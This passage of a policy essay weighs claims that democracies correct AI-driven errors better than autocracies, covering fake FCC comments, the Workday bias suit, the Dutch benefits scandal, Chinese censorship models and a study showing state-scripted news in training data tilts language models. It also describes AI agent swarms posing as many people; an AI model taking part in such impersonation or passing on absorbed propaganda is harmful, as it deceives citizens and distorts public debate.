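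A more basic reply to the essay is that US rulemaking is not a vote. Federal agencies must take comments into account, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains, but their job is to weigh the arguments and evidence. A million copies of a weak argument should count for no more than one. This limits the damage a flood of fake comments can do to a careful agency. It is less reassuring about elected board members who must defend an unpopular rule, and the people who paid for the 2017 campaign clearly thought volume mattered. AI can also invent evidence. An agency that reads carefully may take a made-up plumber's account of what a new rule would cost his business more seriously than an agency that only counts comments.

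Agencies can use AI to sort the comments they receive, as California has done with comments about AI's effects on jobs. Sorting saves staff time but doesn't show whether the person named on a comment exists. Former officials warn that courts may overturn federal rules because of the government's experiments with AI in rulemaking, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

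"Doomed" therefore seems too strong a word for public comment as a whole. It better describes an open inbox, where anyone can send any number of messages under any name. The South Coast district could not establish who had really written to it after months of trying, and that failure is just as serious whether or not CiviClick used AI.

### A forecast of AI swarms

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) forecasts a more elaborate method, in which groups of AI agents pose as many different people and coordinate to fabricate a consensus. In the largest confirmed fraud so far, contractors used lists of names and a student used a script. The paper describes domestic parties and political elites as major drivers of disinformation, alongside foreign states. Farrell and colleagues wrote more about Russia, but the known campaigns behind the fake American comments were domestic.

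*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* recommends countering swarms with constant monitoring by platforms, simulated attacks before elections, tests of how persuasive new models are, and an observatory backed by the United Nations. Most of these measures concern social media and would do little to stop fake comments sent to an air district. But a swarm that spent months posting as local residents might change what real residents believe their neighbors think. Some of them might then write to the board themselves, and their letters would pass any identity check.

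## Whether democracies correct errors better than autocracies

Fake comments and letters make democratic feedback worse, but Farrell and colleagues still expect democracies to cope with machine learning better than autocracies do. Their argument has four steps:

1. Bias from machine learning is easier to see in a democracy.
2. The people it harms can protest and seek redress.
3. Autocracies have no such mechanism.
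4. Machine learning therefore distorts decisions more in autocracies.

Evidence that democracies correct more errors, govern better or last longer than autocracies doesn't show that AI does more damage to autocracies. Suppose that before machine learning a democracy fixed 60 of every 100 serious policy mistakes and an autocracy fixed 30. If machine learning cuts those numbers to 40 and 25, the democracy still corrects more mistakes, but it has lost 20 corrections and the autocracy only five.

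Regimes that govern badly don't always lose power either. Farrell and colleagues mention the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed some 30 million people while provincial officials withheld accurate statistics. The Communist Party, whose policies caused the famine, still rules China.

### A hiring lawsuit

A lawsuit over alleged bias in a hiring algorithm, similar to the essay's example, is now in its fourth year. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). A federal judge has refused to dismiss claims against the company, Sellers reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about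 age.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse Mobley's side permission to sue on behalf of possibly millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday says it only sells software and that employers decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software is biased.

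So applicants do have somewhere to complain, though the process is slow. Seeing the bias is harder than Farrell and colleagues suggest. An applicant knows about her own rejection, but not how often the same employer rejected other people or whether software ranked her. According to Workday, even the applicants' own expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained through the lawsuit doesn't include it.

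Workday also points out that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most job applications end that way. If a biased tool cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 10 percent to 5 percent, 95 out of 100 would get a rejection or silence instead of 90, and only a comparison of rates between groups would reveal the difference. But if Workday's numbers are right, fewer than one in five of these employers used a disputed feature, so those features can't have caused most of the rejections.

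### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents wrongly pursued for childcare benefit debts won redress, but it took most of a decade. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to give benefit applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored highly. They often demanded the whole benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, for debts that could reach tens of thousands of euros.

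The national ombudsman criticized the authority in 2017. Over the next few years, a lawyer for some of the parents, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and two members of parliament exposed much of the rest. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the use of nationality was discriminatory, and a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned in January 2021. The state was still paying compensation in 2025.

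Other checks, such as the courts and elections, did little to correct the error. The highest administrative court upheld demands for full repayment until 2019. Two months after the government resigned, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first in the election, and he stayed in office. People whom the model rated as higher risk because they were not citizens could not vote in that election.

Some of these families would have suffered even without the model, because the law on repayment was harsh and officials also investigated fraud without using it. The case supports the claim about redress better than the claim about visibility. Parents could see the letters demanding money but not the score behind them, and the official finding of discrimination came seven years after the model was introduced.

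### Six systems under two kinds of regime

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six government and police AI systems, four from countries that democracy indexes class as democracies and two from autocracies. They followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current state. They expected the features that help authoritarian practices to differ greatly between regimes, but found them in both.

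Some of the weakest safeguards were in democracies. American police who search the license-plate records of the company Flock Safety must enter a reason, but the reasons are often too vague for a useful audit. Israeli analysts were supposed to check the people whom a system called Lavender marked as militants in Gaza. According to investigative reports, they spent about 20 seconds on each person and confirmed only that the target was male. People in Gaza have no vote in Israel, so the redress that Farrell and colleagues describe was hardly available to them. Russia's law on biometric data exempts law enforcement altogether. By 2022, police had used Sfera, the Moscow metro's facial-recognition system, to identify and detain 141 residents for protesting.

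City officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud. During testing and an early pilot, its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens or had non-Western nationalities. Officials scrapped it after a series of bias audits, citing evidence that it did worse than the existing method. The bias was found much faster than in the childcare case because people with access to all the results compared groups before the system was in full use.

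The one correction in a democracy is weak evidence that democracies correct errors better, because four of the six systems were in democracies and one scrapped at random would come from a democracy two times out of three. Sania and colleagues also looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later work, so they did not measure which regimes correct more. Their evidence on openness is more useful. The only two systems with much public information about their testing, SlimmeCheck and the British police's facial-recognition vans, were both in democracies. But investigators have uncovered more about the technology behind the Chinese police platform in Xinjiang than anyone has about Flock Safety's cameras in the United States.

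### The end of zero-COVID

The claim that autocracies have no way to correct themselves is too strong, even by the essay's own account. Farrell and colleagues write that autocrats have long used petitions and secret opinion surveys to learn what people think. They also describe how Xi Jinping acknowledged flaws in his campaign against rural poverty, including cases where officials moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics. Xi had therefore found out about at least some of the false figures.

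The largest test came three months after the essay appeared. Farrell and colleagues had criticized China's zero-COVID policy, which kept infections low but required huge lockdowns. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* recounts how protests against the policy grew over months despite heavy censorship and surveillance. They ended in the "white paper" protests of late November 2022, in which people held up blank sheets and some criticized the central leadership directly. On December 7 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

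The protests may not have been decisive, since a more contagious variant was spreading and the lockdowns were damaging the economy. But the leaders abandoned a policy they had defended for almost three years, which a system with no means of correction couldn't have done. The case fits a weaker premise, that an autocracy is likely to correct its errors late and that people take serious risks to make it do so.

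The two kinds of regime differed more clearly in what people could safely do than in how late the correction came. The Chinese government changed course within two weeks of the protests spreading across the country, while Dutch parents waited years. But Dutch journalists could publish documents, members of parliament could question ministers, and an inquiry then set out who had failed. Chinese police detained protesters, and the government held no public inquiry, so officials have less to learn from next time.

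Outsiders may also undercount the errors that autocracies correct. If a ministry quietly drops a bad policy because of a secret survey, nobody outside will hear of it.

### Eddie Yang's experiment

In 2023 Farrell wrote that the essay's boldly stated arguments were better described as "plausibility claims". He was introducing work by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who had independently made a similar argument and tested it with data.

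In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang examines how censorship and repression affect an AI system that learns from social media posts. He took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company had built for that purpose, to approximate what real censors use. He reports that the system becomes less accurate at censorship as repression increases. The abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), adds that the drop in accuracy is larger in a crisis, when people say what they really think.

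Suppose citizens have 50 ways of criticizing the government, but out of fear use only the five mildest in public. A model trained on their posts will recognize those five. Doubling the number of posts adds more examples of the same five and none of the other 45, so when a crisis comes and people use all 50, the model misses most of them.

Yang found much the same thing. Adding more censored posts barely helped, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved accuracy significantly. Nathan Law (2026), a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist, is more skeptical of this remedy. He writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that political talk on Chinese sites relies on puns and code words that differ from the language of Western platforms. He cites academic simulations in which outside data did not make up for the bias in censored data. Both accounts can be true,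 because foreign posts can improve a model a good deal without making it as accurate as it would be if people in the country spoke freely. Law adds that human censors still make the final decision in unclear cases.

The experiment is good evidence that repression spoils the data an autocrat's software learns from. But it includes no comparison with democracies, so it can't show that AI damages feedback more in autocracies. It also measures success at censorship rather than at governing. Farrell and colleagues worried that machines would remove complaints so efficiently that leaders would stop hearing about their mistakes, but officials could still read any complaints the software missed. The greater danger for a ruler is using the same kind of model to monitor public opinion, because it would show no sign of unrest until people were already protesting.

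*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes another difficulty, that of setting the threshold at which a system flags posts or people as suspicious. If the threshold is low, the authorities punish many harmless people and cause anger, but if it is high, they miss real threats. The Chinese authorities have gone back and forth between the two.

### Control without understanding

A government can know little about why people are angry and still stop them from protesting. In "AI-tocracy", published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023, the economist Martin Beraja and three co-authors matched local unrest in China with government contracts for facial recognition. Where there was more unrest, police and other local agencies bought more of the technology, as Beraja explains in ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. The purchases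 reduced later unrest, according to *AI-tocracy*, the Harvard Fairbank Center's summary of a talk by his co-author David Yang. The contracts also helped the companies innovate, which could give the police better tools against future protests.

This doesn't contradict Eddie Yang's results, because the two tasks need different data. Software that detects dissent in text has to be trained on how unhappy people talk, and frightened people stop talking that way. Facial recognition matches faces to photographs, and self-censorship doesn't change a person's face. The police can therefore identify who came to a demonstration against a lockdown without learning anything about whether the lockdown was working.

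Suppressing protest can leave a government less informed. Protest was one of the few ways Chinese leaders could learn how unpopular zero-COVID had become, and cameras that deter people from protesting would remove that source of information. "AI-tocracy" therefore gives some support to the claim that AI worsens the feedback autocracies receive, but it counts against the claim that democracies will last longer. The evidence that technology helps tyrannies survive, as Harari fears, is stronger than the essay suggests, although the white paper protests show that cameras do not always prevent unrest.

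### When a democracy attacks its own feedback

This all assumes a democracy keeps its feedback channels open. On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The bureau routinely revises its figures because some employers answer its survey late.

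Economists from both parties objected, including William Beach, whom Trump had picked to run the bureau in his first term. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, to replace McEntarfer, but the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September after widespread criticism. The bureau kept publishing unwelcome figures. In September it estimated that employers had 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than it had first reported.

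Critics could speak freely and probably helped to stop one appointment, but McEntarfer did not get her job back. Every later commissioner knows that a bad report can get them fired. Wallace described a similar incentive in his research on inflated growth figures in Chinese provinces. American officials would find it harder to hide false numbers for long, because private payroll companies and state unemployment offices keep their own records.

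Although the firing had nothing to do with machine learning, it matters to the argument because independent statistics are one way to discover that an algorithm or a policy has gone wrong. A country can lose that advantage while still holding elections.

### Data that crosses borders

The comparison also treats democracies and autocracies as separate systems, although their software is trained on much of the same internet text. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) argue that posts from free countries help autocracies build better censors, as in the Twitter experiment, and that autocracies' censorship and propaganda shape the text that companies in democracies use to train their models.

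Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that Wikipedia is unavailable in mainland China, where the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has more than 27 million entries. Chinese-language Wikipedia has about 1.3 million, so a developer who needs Chinese text will find far more government-approved text. When Yang asked ChatGPT why Mao Zedong was a great leader, it praised him more in Chinese than in English.

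Farrell and colleagues warned that false beliefs might spread from autocracies to democracies, and there is now much better evidence for one route, the text used to train language models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of training text for passages that overlapped with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found such passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of those in Chinese. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

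They then trained a small open model further on articles scripted by the state. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, so the language alone doesn't explain the result. Commercial models also gave more favorable answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models gave more favorable answers about governments that controlled the media more tightly, though this is only a correlation.

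Filtering out the propaganda would be difficult. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.
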